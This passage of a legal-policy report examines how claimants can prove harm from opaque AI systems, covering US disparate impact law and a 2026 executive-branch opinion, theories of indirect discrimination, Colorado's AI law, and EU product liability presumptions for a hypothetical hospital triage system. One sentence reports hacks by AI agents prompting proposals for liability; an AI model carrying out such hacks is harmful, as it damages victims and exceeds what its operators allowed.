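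On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, took up Scalia's suggestion and told the EEOC that disparate impact liability is constitutional only as a way of detecting likely intent. It relied mainly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights case in which the Supreme Court held that a ban on discriminatory election results applies only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

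The Office considers each of its conditions essential:

| | How courts have generally read Title VII | The Office's reading | Consequence for the retailer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the claim | To remove unjustified barriers | To expose likely intent | There may be no intent to expose |
| Causation | The claimant proves that the practice causes the disparity | The same, with facts pleaded from the start and outside causes excluded | The retailer will blame schooling or work history |
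| Business necessity | The employer proves it; courts disagree on how strictly | The practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful | A weak correlation with performance is probably enough |
| Alternatives | A second route to victory if the employer proves necessity | The claimant always needs one that works equally well at no greater cost | The claimant must beat a model that only the provider can retrain |

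The Office presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are job-related. It also objects to the Uniform Guidelines for listing 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with performance. The employer wins if the cost or effectiveness of an alternative is reasonably debatable.

The first row matters most for opaque AI. A supervisor who keeps rejecting Black candidates on vague grounds may be hiding a motive, and statistics can help reveal it. The retailer's managers, however, bought a product whose parameters came from training on examples, so a gap in its output is weak evidence of what any person wanted. The applicants lose the same interviews either way, but their claim becomes weaker the less any person shaped the result.

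Knowing about the gap would not be enough to prove discriminatory purpose either. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts preference for military veterans, nearly all of them men. The Court defined discriminatory purpose as acting because of an effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. Under that test, a retailer that measured the racial gap and kept the model because it was cheap would be acting lawfully.

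On the Office's reading, the most promising remaining case would be against an employer that refuses an alternative that costs nothing. Suppose the retailer could replace Model X with the equally accurate Model Y at no extra cost. If it keeps X, a court could suspect its motive. But the Office would also treat a switch made only to narrow the gap as intentional discrimination, so the retailer would risk a claim either way. The two positions seem incompatible.

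The narrower reading would also hurt white and male applicants, because a white man who could show only an unexplained gap would have as little evidence of intent as a Black woman. The Office insists that disparate impact law protects majorities and minorities equally, and many recent audits found models that favoured Black or female candidates.

### What the opinion can and cannot change

The best answer to the Office comes from the statute. When Congress amended the law in 1991, it provided damages for intentional discrimination and expressly excluded practices that are unlawful because of their disparate impact. If disparate impact were only a means of proving intent, there would be nothing to exclude. The statute also lets the claimant win if the employer fails to prove business necessity *or* refuses a suitable alternative, but the Office requires proof of an alternative in every case.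 And a presumption that tests are job-related is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires the employer to demonstrate that they are.

*Griggs* is a problem for the Office as well, because the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power while accepting that it had no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of such intent, given the company's segregated workforce and when it introduced its tests. The Office describes Duke Power fairly, but the Court did not base its ruling on that risk.

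The present Supreme Court might still accept the Office's view. The law in *Callais* also referred to results, yet the Court read it to require a strong inference of intent. *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a supportive post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, predicts that the EEOC will sue companies that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate impact claims. Such suits would put the constitutional question directly before the courts.

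For now the opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind judges. It does not amend Title VII or remove private claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). It also does not cover age claims, because courts applying the Constitution review age classifications less strictly than racial ones. The opinion therefore threatens the claims of the 15,000 people in the Workday age collective less than those of the Black applicants who want to sue in the same case.

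### Discrimination without a discriminator

Someone who accepts that disparate impact law is constitutional may still think "discrimination" is the wrong word for what it prohibits. In ordinary speech, discriminating against people means treating them worse because of who they are. The retailer treats everybody alike, and nobody there thinks less of Black applicants, so calling it a discriminator seems to accuse it of something it has not done.

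The philosopher and lawyer Benjamin Eidelson developed this thought in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). He argues that discrimination means treating people differently because of a perceived difference between them, and that it is wrong in itself when it is disrespectful, meaning that it fails to give someone's interests or autonomy the weight they deserve. He thinks it is unhelpful to class indirect discrimination as discrimination. A model cannot respect or disrespect anyone, so on this view a court would have to look for disrespect in the people who chose it.

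Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish philosopher, accepted the term but denied that what it describes is always unjust. His 2014 article *Indirect Discrimination is Not Necessarily Unjust* makes three points:

- A disadvantage in one respect, such as hiring, need not be unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just.
- Justice is owed to individuals, but indirect discrimination law compares group averages. A change that closes the gap may help the best-off members of one group at the expense of the worst-off members of another.
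- If any gap between groups were unjust in itself, removing it by making the better-off group worse off would be an improvement in at least one way, which many people find absurd.

These are good reasons not to treat every disparity as an injustice, but the law already avoids doing so. An employer with an adequate justification wins, however large the disparity. The law can therefore rest on the more modest idea that nobody should have to bear a burden that serves no sufficient purpose, particularly when it falls mainly on people who already bear other burdens. A fair distribution elsewhere in life doesn't justify keeping the retailer's useless test.

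The law also already imposes liability without blame. An employer pays for its driver's careless accident even if it chose and trained the driver well. Title VII distinguishes liability from blame by reserving punitive damages for intentional discrimination. The word "discrimination" still implies blame when newspapers report that a company was found liable, which is a reason to give this kind of liability a better name.

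### Which theories need a mechanism?

Philosophers who defend the law disagree about what is wrong with indirect discrimination, and the disagreement matters when nobody can explain the disparity.

Deborah Hellman, an American legal philosopher, argued in 2018 that people have a duty not to compound earlier injustice. If an insurer charges a woman more because her violent partner makes her a worse risk, it harms her again because of the harm she has already suffered. Hellman's argument fits *Griggs* well, because Duke Power's diploma rule penalised Black workers for lacking schooling that the state had denied them. It does not fit *Essop*, because nobody knew why minority-ethnic candidates failed the Core Skills Assessment, so nobody could show that the test penalised them for an earlier wrong.

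The Canadian philosopher Sophia Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality* (2020), holds that discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in three ways. It can subordinate a group, deny people a basic good they need to participate in society as equals, or take away their freedom to make choices without constantly having to consider how their race or sex might count against them. A court can judge the first two largely from the effect and its social setting. The third is harder to assess without knowing what a system penalises.

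Tarunabh Khaitan, who criticised the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Essop*, argues in *A Theory of Discrimination Law* (2015) that the law has a broader purpose, which is to reduce lasting and substantial disadvantages between groups because they limit people's freedom to live the lives they choose. On this theory, the law can properly target a practice that adds to these disadvantages, regardless of how the practice works.

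| Theory | What is wrong | What a court must know about the retailer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Eidelson | Disrespect | Why people were treated differently, and what those responsible had in mind |
| Hellman | Compounding earlier injustice | Which traits it penalises, and whether injustice produced them |
| Moreau | Subordination, loss of a basic good, or loss of freedom to choose | Its effect and setting; for the third wrong, often the traits as well |
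| Khaitan | Adding to lasting group disadvantage | Its effect, and how the groups stand in society |

Hellman's theory may describe the clearest cases, but it can't support liability in the cases nobody can explain. Khaitan's theory can, and so can most of Moreau's. In 2021, writing about predictive algorithms, Eidelson himself thought the worry about perpetuating patterns of inequality was much stronger than the worry about compounding past injustice. So someone can refuse to call an effect "discrimination" and still see a reason to regulate it.

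The difficulty with Khaitan's theory is that lasting group disadvantage explains why society should act but not why this retailer should pay. The retailer did not create the inequality, and its competitors may contribute just as much to it. The best answer is that the retailer controls a practice that worsens the inequality and has been unable to justify that practice. This is a poor reason for a crushing penalty but an adequate one for ordering a change and compensating people for places they lost.

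### Managing the number

A law triggered by a measured gap gives companies a reason to shrink that gap, even in ways that don't reduce the harm. In the original hiring example, the retailer could bring the groups' rates together by selecting 36 more people from group B, or by selecting 54 fewer from group A, which would help nobody.

Meta's system for housing advertisements sometimes levelled down in this way, and New York employers have used data pooled from other companies to meet their audit duty. In both cases the rules set a formula in advance that a company could satisfy without benefiting the protected group.

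A court deciding an indirect discrimination claim is harder to game because it can choose the measure after seeing what the company did. It can look at the cut-off, the interviews or the number of people selected, and ask why any of them changed. UK and EU law set no fixed threshold, which is an advantage here, although it makes compliance harder. The objection is stronger against a regulator that publishes one ratio and checks nothing else.

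### Better than the people it replaces

A company that replaces biased recruiters with a less biased model may increase its legal risk, because software keeps better records than recruiters do. In the earlier example, where recruiters did worse without the tool, four more Black applicants get interviews when the retailer uses the model, but its logs now show a ten-point gap.

Three studies suggest that tools with unequal results can leave a disadvantaged group no worse off, or even help it:

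- The economists David Autor and David Scarborough (2008) studied a national retail chain whose 1,363 stores replaced informal screening with a computerised test. Minority applicants scored lower on it, but the stores hired just as many of them as before, and new staff stayed at least 10% longer. The old screening had probably been about as biased as the test.
- Abigail Wozniak (2015) found that state laws favourable to drug testing raised Black employment in industries that test by between 7% and 30%. Employers had apparently assumed more drug use among Black applicants than there was, and the test let applicants prove otherwise.
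- Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws that removed questions about criminal records from application forms. Among employers that dropped the question, white applicants' advantage in callbacks grew from 7% to 43%. Without the information, employers seem to have guessed by race.

These findings give good reason to doubt that removing a tool with a disparate impact always helps the people it excludes. But they concern simple tests that everyone could understand, and they do not show that liability kept good tools off the market. The retail chain would have had a strong defence, since it could prove that the test improved hiring. Disparate impact law also applied while AI screening became routine, so it cannot have deterred employers much, although some may have held back or chosen cheaper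 tools without testing them.

The law can reduce the remaining unfairness by taking the previous process into account. A claimant who relies on an alternative must propose one with a smaller disparity, which rules out the retailer's old recruiters. A UK tribunal could count the improvement over them in the employer's favour when it weighs proportionality, though not as a complete defence. Courts could also reduce the incentive to avoid software by examining recruiters' unrecorded judgments more closely, as *Watson* allows.

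### Correcting without learning

A company that retrains its model until the gap closes may never discover what was wrong, so other companies may learn nothing from the case. Plane crash investigations aim to find the cause so that other airlines can avoid it, but a discrimination settlement may end with a payment and a denial of liability. Neither Meta's settlement nor SafeRent's required an explanation of how the system produced the disparity.

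But measuring an effect is often the first step towards explaining it. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. That disparity led the researchers to check what the algorithm predicted, which was the cost of care. The health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

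The researchers had inputs, outputs and health records that outsiders rarely get, and no court had ordered them to investigate. But a lawsuit can provide both the records and a reason to examine them. An approaching hearing was the only reason the Home Office disclosed that it had never validated its promotion test. Requiring claimants to explain the effect before they could obtain such evidence would lead to fewer explanations. If lawmakers want other companies to learn from these cases, they could require defendants to publish what they found, or give a regulator the power to investigate.

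### The federal withdrawal

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact when they enforce discrimination law. The EEOC, the Justice Department and the Department of Energy withdrew guidance on the subject that year, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Transportation Department rescinded its disparate impact regulation in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department changed its rules on 23 July, with immediate effect and without public comment.

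Consumer protection agencies have moved in the same direction. The Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate impact cases, saying they exceed its powers and force companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Fair housing groups sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in May over its changes to fair lending rules, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports another suit by a civil rights group.

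EEOC commissioners voted in October to rescind 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, according to *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026). The agency has also sent the White House, for review, its plan to withdraw the decades-old guidelines on hiring tests, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

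The effect on individuals depends on the statute. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers schools and other bodies that receive federal money. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), individuals have been unable to sue under Title VI for disparate impact, so they relied on the agencies that have now withdrawn. A student whose school uses an opaque model to flag misconduct has lost the main federal route to a remedy. Job applicants can still sue under Title VII after filing a charge with the EEOC and receiving notice of their right to sue. But they can no longer expect the EEOC to investigate for them, so those who need an employer's logs and a statistician will have to get them without its help.

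The next major ruling may come from a school admissions case in which the Supreme Court has agreed to consider the role of disparate impact evidence. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the decision could affect employment law too.

### States going the other way

New York has amended its Human Rights Law so that a neutral employment practice can be unlawful because of its effects, without proof of motive. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted rules that set out how disparate impact claims work under its discrimination law, including claims about automated tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect.

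California's employment rules on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, are particularly useful to claimants. They require employers to keep the relevant records for four years, while the EU's AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for six months. As in Connecticut, a court may consider the employer's efforts to test for bias. California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

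The Justice Department could try to override state disparate impact laws. Title VII leaves state discrimination law in place except where it requires or permits something that Title VII forbids. If courts accepted that changing a practice to reduce a racial gap is intentional discrimination, employers would argue that state disparate impact laws require discrimination that Title VII forbids. The executive order told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides these state laws, but according to National Law Review, it is unclear how receptive courts would be.

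### Colorado's retreat from a duty of care

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, requiring developers and deployers of AI to use reasonable care to prevent it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, before it had taken effect, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on 24 April. The department argued that liability based on "statistics alone" would force companies to take demographics into account when they build their systems, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. It also argued that this would "distort" the models' outputs, according to another firm's summary, Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

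The complaint about distortion depends on the assumption that a model has one correct output and that any change distorts it. This assumption is reasonable when a change would make the predictions less accurate, but it doesn't apply to a choice between Models X and Y, which are equally accurate and differ only in whom they wrongly reject.

No court had to decide, because on 14 May Colorado's governor signed a replacement law that drops the duty of care and the requirements for risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The privacy group EPIC criticised the loss of these safeguards in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

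The new law mainly requires information. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists duties that begin on 1 January 2027:

- Developers must tell deployers about the system's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data they trained it on.
- Deployers must tell people when they are dealing with such a system, and explain its role within 30 days of a decision that goes against them.
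- People may correct wrong data about themselves and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.
- Both kinds of company must keep records of their compliance for at least three years.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the office must usually first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. The details are still unsettled. The attorney general's office published revised draft rules in October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses needed at least twelve months to comply and that the state had not estimated the cost.

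Colorado removed a duty based on fault but left its existing discrimination law in place. Private claimants can still sue under that law, and courts will divide fault between developer and deployer by their relative responsibility, according to Alston & Bird. The law also voids contract terms that indemnify either company for its own discrimination, as Ogletree Deakins notes, so a retailer in Denver cannot shift all its liability to its provider by contract. A rejected applicant there will soon be entitled to know that software played a part in the decision, but will still have to find out how the software treated other applicants.

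## Harms other than discrimination

An AI system can hurt many people without treating any protected group worse than another. Suppose a hospital uses one for triage, sorting emergency patients by how urgently they need treatment. In a year the system sorts 100,000 patients. Staff later find 300 who had a dangerous condition, such as sepsis or a heart attack, but whom the system rated as low priority and the delay harmed. The hospital had expected 200 such cases. The extra 100 are spread evenly across races, sexes and ages, and nobody can explain them.

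Under the probability of causation formula, the chance that any one of these patients was an extra case is 100 ÷ 300, or 33%. Each patient would therefore fail to prove that the system more likely than not caused their injury. If all 300 sued and the court had only the totals, the hospital would pay nothing for the roughly 100 injuries the system caused.

### What discrimination law supplies

Discrimination law specifies which groups a court should compare. The software screened Black and white applicants in the same year, so the retailer's records contain both selection rates. The hospital's figure of 200 is hypothetical, and no statute defines it. It could be the number of cases that the nurses who used to do triage would have missed, the number the best system on sale would have missed, or the number patients are entitled to expect. If the nurses would have missed 400 and the best system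 200, then the hospital's system, which missed 300, prevented 100 injuries compared with the nurses but caused 100 compared with the best system.

The Equality Act also makes an unjustified group disadvantage unlawful in itself, whereas no general rule of negligence law forbids a hospital to miss more cases than expected. The hospital owes each patient reasonable care, and it may have met that duty despite the extra missed cases if it tested and monitored its system properly. People who lose only money have even more difficulty claiming, because negligence law in many countries restricts claims for financial loss without injury or property damage. They often depend on their contracts, which may not help. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), for example, JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent makes.

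Finally, an employer knows roughly what it has to prove to justify a disparity. The hospital might argue that its system halves waiting times, but courts have no settled test for deciding how many missed heart attacks that would justify. Even a defendant who had a good reason for its actions may have to pay for the harm. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm because leaving would have been reckless. Minnesota's Supreme Court agreed that they had acted prudently, but still made the owner pay $500 for damage to the dock. By the same reasoning, the hospital could be right to keep its system running and still owe compensation to the patients it harms.

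### Where the expected figure comes from

The obvious comparison is with the previous year, when nurses sorted 100,000 patients and missed 200 cases. The rise from 200 to 300 missed cases is unlikely to be due to chance. Counts of rare, independent events vary by roughly their square root, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(300 + 200), or about 22 cases, and the increase of 100 is about 4.5 standard deviations. The extra cases make up an estimated 20% to 44% of the 300 missed (95% range).

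The hospital would do better to argue that its patients have changed. Suppose it now treats more high-risk people:

| Type of patient | Last year | Missed by nurses | This year | Expected at the nurses' rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 80,000 | 80 (0.1%) | 70,000 | 70 |
| Higher risk | 20,000 | 120 (0.6%) | 30,000 | 180 |
| All | 100,000 | 200 | 100,000 | 250 |

The expected figure rises to 250, and the share of extra cases falls to 17%. This adjustment is fair if it uses facts staff recorded before triage, such as age or arrival by ambulance. Adjusting for the priority the system assigned would hide the system's effect, just as controlling for the model's score would in a hiring case.

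The hospital may also have changed how it counts missed cases. If it began phoning patients after discharge when it introduced the system, it would find missed cases that it used to overlook. If staff found only 80% of missed cases last year, the nurses actually missed 250.

Randomly assigning patients to the nurses or the system would avoid most of these arguments. With 50,000 patients in each group and the original rates, there would be about 150 missed cases in one group and 100 in the other, a gap of 3.2 standard deviations. With 5,000 in each group, there would be about 15 and 10, a gap of only one standard deviation, so a small hospital would have to pool its results with those of other hospitals.

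Even if everyone agreed that the nurses would have missed 200 of this year's patients, the share of missed patients injured because of the system could be more than a third, because the formula leaves out the people the system helped, as it does in hiring. Suppose the system caught 60 of those 200 patients, missed the other 140, and also missed 160 whom the nurses would have caught. It would still have missed 300 in total, but 160 of them, or 53%, would have been injured because of the system, which is enough to pass the usual threshold.

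To find out, experienced nurses could sort the old records again without knowing the system's rating or what happened to the patient. This would also help to show which patients have strong claims. A patient whom nine out of ten nurses would have sent straight to a doctor has a strong claim, and the nurses don't need to know how the system works.

### Doctrines that already do without a mechanism

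In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool onto a man in the street, and no witness could say why. The English court held that barrels do not fall out of warehouses unless someone is careless, so the flour dealer had to answer the claim. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". It lets a court infer negligence when the defendant was in control and that kind of accident ordinarily doesn't happen without negligence.

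The principle would suit a hospital whose software ordered a hundred times the safe dose of a drug without anyone checking the order, but not the triage case, because careful nurses miss emergencies too. It also relies on experience of how accidents usually happen, which nobody has with a new kind of system.

Section 3 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of US law, allows a similar inference about defects. The claimant need not identify a specific defect if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not solely the result of other causes. One example is a driver's seat that collapses in a nearly new car. A federal judge in California took a comparable approach to software in 2013, in litigation over Toyotas that accelerated unexpectedly. The judge let one driver's claim go to a jury even though her experts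 could not identify the exact software error behind her crash.

This malfunction rule fits an AI system that plainly breaks down, for instance by giving every patient the same rating for an hour. It fits less well when a system misjudges one ambiguous patient, because even a good system sometimes does that. The system may be defective if it makes such errors too often, but a single incident can't show how often it makes them. The rule is also meant for sellers of products, and US courts generally treat hospitals as providers of services.

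Epidemiology studies rates directly and does not need a mechanism either. But the relative risk in the triage case is only 1.5, so courts that require a doubling of risk would reject every individual claim.

Some courts have made exceptions. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an office worker at a factory in Cheshire had died of mesothelioma after exposure to asbestos that raised her risk by only 18%. The UK Supreme Court still held her employer liable, because under English law a material increase in risk is enough for liability for that disease. The exception began with cases in which several employers had exposed a worker to asbestos and scientists could not determine whose asbestos was responsible. Applying it to triage would require the hospital to fully compensate all 300 patients, and English courts have been reluctant to extend it much beyond mesothelioma.

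*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) also concerned an unknown source. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug intended to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed it for her tumours. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not identify which one had made the doses her mother took. California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made those doses.

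*Sindell* is useful here because it shows that a defendant can pay for roughly the amount of harm it caused without anyone matching that harm to particular victims. The facts were different, though. The claimant knew what had injured her and couldn't identify the seller. The hospital's patients know whose system sorted them, and logs will usually show which model it used, but they can't tell whether the system made a difference. Different companies' AI models also vary in ways that doses of one drug don't.

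The EU's Court of Justice faced greater scientific uncertainty in *Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15, 2017). A Frenchman developed multiple sclerosis soon after a course of hepatitis B vaccinations, and medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The Court held that a national judge may infer a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the timing, the lack of a family history of the disease and a significant number of reported similar cases. But it also held that national law may not treat a fixed list of such facts as automatic proof.

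This lets a court act without a known mechanism or a scientific consensus, but it relies heavily on how the judge assesses coincidences. Timing is especially weak evidence in triage, because every patient goes through the system shortly before the outcome. The nurses' second opinions would be better evidence of the kind the Court had in mind.

### Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, EU law will contain presumptions written partly with AI in mind. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless, and counts software as a product. As corrected in May, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification may bring them under the new rules, according to Jones Day's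 *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Article 10 keeps the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but makes several exceptions. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as required, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused any damage "of a kind typically consistent with the defect".

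Article 10(4) covers claimants who still cannot prove their case. For a patient suing the company that made the triage system, it would work like this:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and the company discloses what it has.
2. The patient argues that proving the defect or the causal link is still excessively difficult, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity.
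3. The patient shows that a defect is likely, or that the defect is a likely cause of the injury, depending on which is too difficult to prove.
4. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both.
5. The company can contest any of these steps or rebut the presumption.

Recital 48, one of the paragraphs that explain the Directive's purpose, applies the second step to opaque systems. Its example, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant must argue that the case is too difficult but does not have to prove this or describe the system's characteristics. As in *Essop*, the claimant has no duty to explain a mechanism.

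The patients have a reasonable chance of establishing a defect. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a product is meant to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to do so, and the recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. A triage system has a similar purpose, and 100 extra missed cases suggest that it serves that purpose badly. But a product isn't defective just because a better one is on the market, so the patients can't rely only on a rival system that misses 200.

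Causation is harder to establish. The Directive does not define "likely". Recital 48 contrasts it with the high degree of probability that national courts often demand, but a one-in-three chance still seems too low. The presumption for typical damage may not help either, because the recitals limit it to damage that the defect typically causes, and this defect causes only a third of the missed cases. Even if a court applied the presumption, the company could cite the same figures to show that each patient would probably have been missed anyway. Article 10 therefore helps patients who cannot explain the system, but it does much less when they cannot tell which of the 300 missed cases the defect caused.

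The company could also rebut the presumption by showing that the expected figure should have been 300, or that the nurse on duty ignored the system's rating. A separate defence protects it if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence depends on whether people could have discovered the defect, not whether they could have explained it, so it should not cover a high rate of missed cases that anyone could have found by counting.

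### When a deployer counts as a manufacturer

A hospital that buys a triage system and uses it as intended is not a manufacturer, so the Directive does not make it liable. It can become one in several ways:

- It builds the system itself. The definition includes anyone who develops a product "for their own use". The recitals extend the Directive to products made to provide publicly funded services, so a public hospital could be covered.
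- It has the system designed for it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on the product.
- It substantially modifies somebody else's system outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service.

Substantial modification matters most for AI. Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also changes or increases the hazard. Retraining an adult triage model on children's records could qualify, but switching to another setting that the manufacturer provides probably would not.

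Becoming a manufacturer would change little for the retailer, because the Directive compensates only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. According to its recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss should not trigger liability by themselves.

Countries can still hold a mere user liable under other rules. In 2000, a heated mattress with a faulty temperature control burned a 13-year-old boy during surgery at a hospital in Besançon. French law made public hospitals liable for defective equipment even if they were not at fault. The Court of Justice held in *Dutrueux* (C-495/10, 2011) that the previous directive allowed this because it did not cover service providers that merely use a product. The new directive's list of liable businesses also omits mere users, so the same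 reasoning should hold. Under such a rule, a patient could sue the hospital instead of a software company abroad, but would still have to prove that the system caused the injury.

### National laws on the eve of the deadline

EU directives generally take effect through national legislation, and many countries will be late. In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany has since passed its law, which covers AI systems and takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). On 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry's draft (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The bill that a Swedish parliamentary committee backed in November would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet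 säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

If a country misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to read new presumptions into an old statute.

The national versions may also differ on what counts as "excessive difficulties", the point that matters most for opaque systems. The Directive doesn't generally let countries give claimants more or less protection, but Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals describe these difficulties in less demanding terms. A business group, the European Justice Forum, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* (2026).

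### The directive that would have covered deployers

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), it covered fault-based claims against anyone, including the users of an AI system, for any damage that national law recognises. A hospital, a bank or the retailer could therefore have been a defendant.

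The proposal contained two presumptions. If a defendant disobeyed a court order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care. The other concerned causation and had three main conditions, as McCormick (2022), in *New EU liability rules on AI*, and the proposal itself set out:

1. The defendant had breached a duty directly intended to prevent the damage.
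2. It was reasonably likely that this breach had influenced what the AI system did or failed to do.
3. The system's output, or its failure to produce one, had led to the damage.

The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output. Suppose the hospital had ignored the manufacturer's instruction to check the system's results every month. A patient would not have had to show how monthly checks would have changed a particular rating, which is nearly impossible with an opaque model. But the patient would still have had to prove that the hospital missed the checks and that the rating led to the injury. A hospital that did all its checks and still had 100 extra missed cases would not have been liable.

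The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The withdrawal became official that October. A patient suing a European hospital over an AI system must therefore rely on national negligence law and whatever help with proof it offers, unless the country has a rule like the French one. Customers who lose money through a bank's system have even less legal protection, since product liability doesn't cover them.

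The argument resumed in October, when Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Kokalari confuses regulation with compensation. The Act imposes duties that may prevent some injuries, but it does not give an injured patient a right to damages.

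Recent hacks by AI agents prompted much of this debate. They also led a group of US senators to seek civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The victim of a hack usually knows that something went wrong, but the hospital's patients may never find out, so a law designed around hacking might do little for them.

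### Four ways to fill the gap

Suppose each injury costs €60,000, so that the system did €6 million of damage through its 100 extra cases. The main proposals would produce quite different results:

| Proposal | What the hospital pays | What each of the 300 patients receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, with the usual proof of causation | Nothing, on the group figures alone | Nothing |
| Strict liability, with causation presumed and not rebutted | €18 million | €60,000 |
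| Proportional liability | €6 million | €20,000 |
| Claim by a regulator | Up to €6 million, or the cost of changing the system | Whatever the regulator distributes |
| Compensation fund | A levy shared with other hospitals or providers | Up to €60,000 |

Under strict liability, the patient would not have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove causation, so the problem of the 33% would remain. Presuming causation would make the hospital pay for 200 injuries that would have happened anyway, and might lead it to go back to nurses even if they were no better. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) regards strict liability as workable for some AI harms but argues that private insurance covers unexpected losses more efficiently. Insurance would pay the patients, but it would give the hospital little reason to fix its system unless its premiums rose with its missed cases.

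Some courts already award a share of the loss in cases of missed diagnosis. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor had negligently failed to detect a patient's stomach cancer when the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival. The state's highest court upheld an award of $328,125, which was 37.5% of the full damages of $875,000. The House of Lords refused such a claim by three votes to two in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), in which a doctor's mistake cut a patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%.

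Proportional liability fits the hospital's figures best, because it charges the hospital only for the harm it caused. However, both of those cases began with a careless doctor. If the rule applied without fault, the hospital's liability would depend entirely on the expected figure, and each change of ten cases in that figure would change what the hospital owes by €600,000. Like the shared award for the retailer's applicants, the rule would also compensate people who lost nothing through the system.

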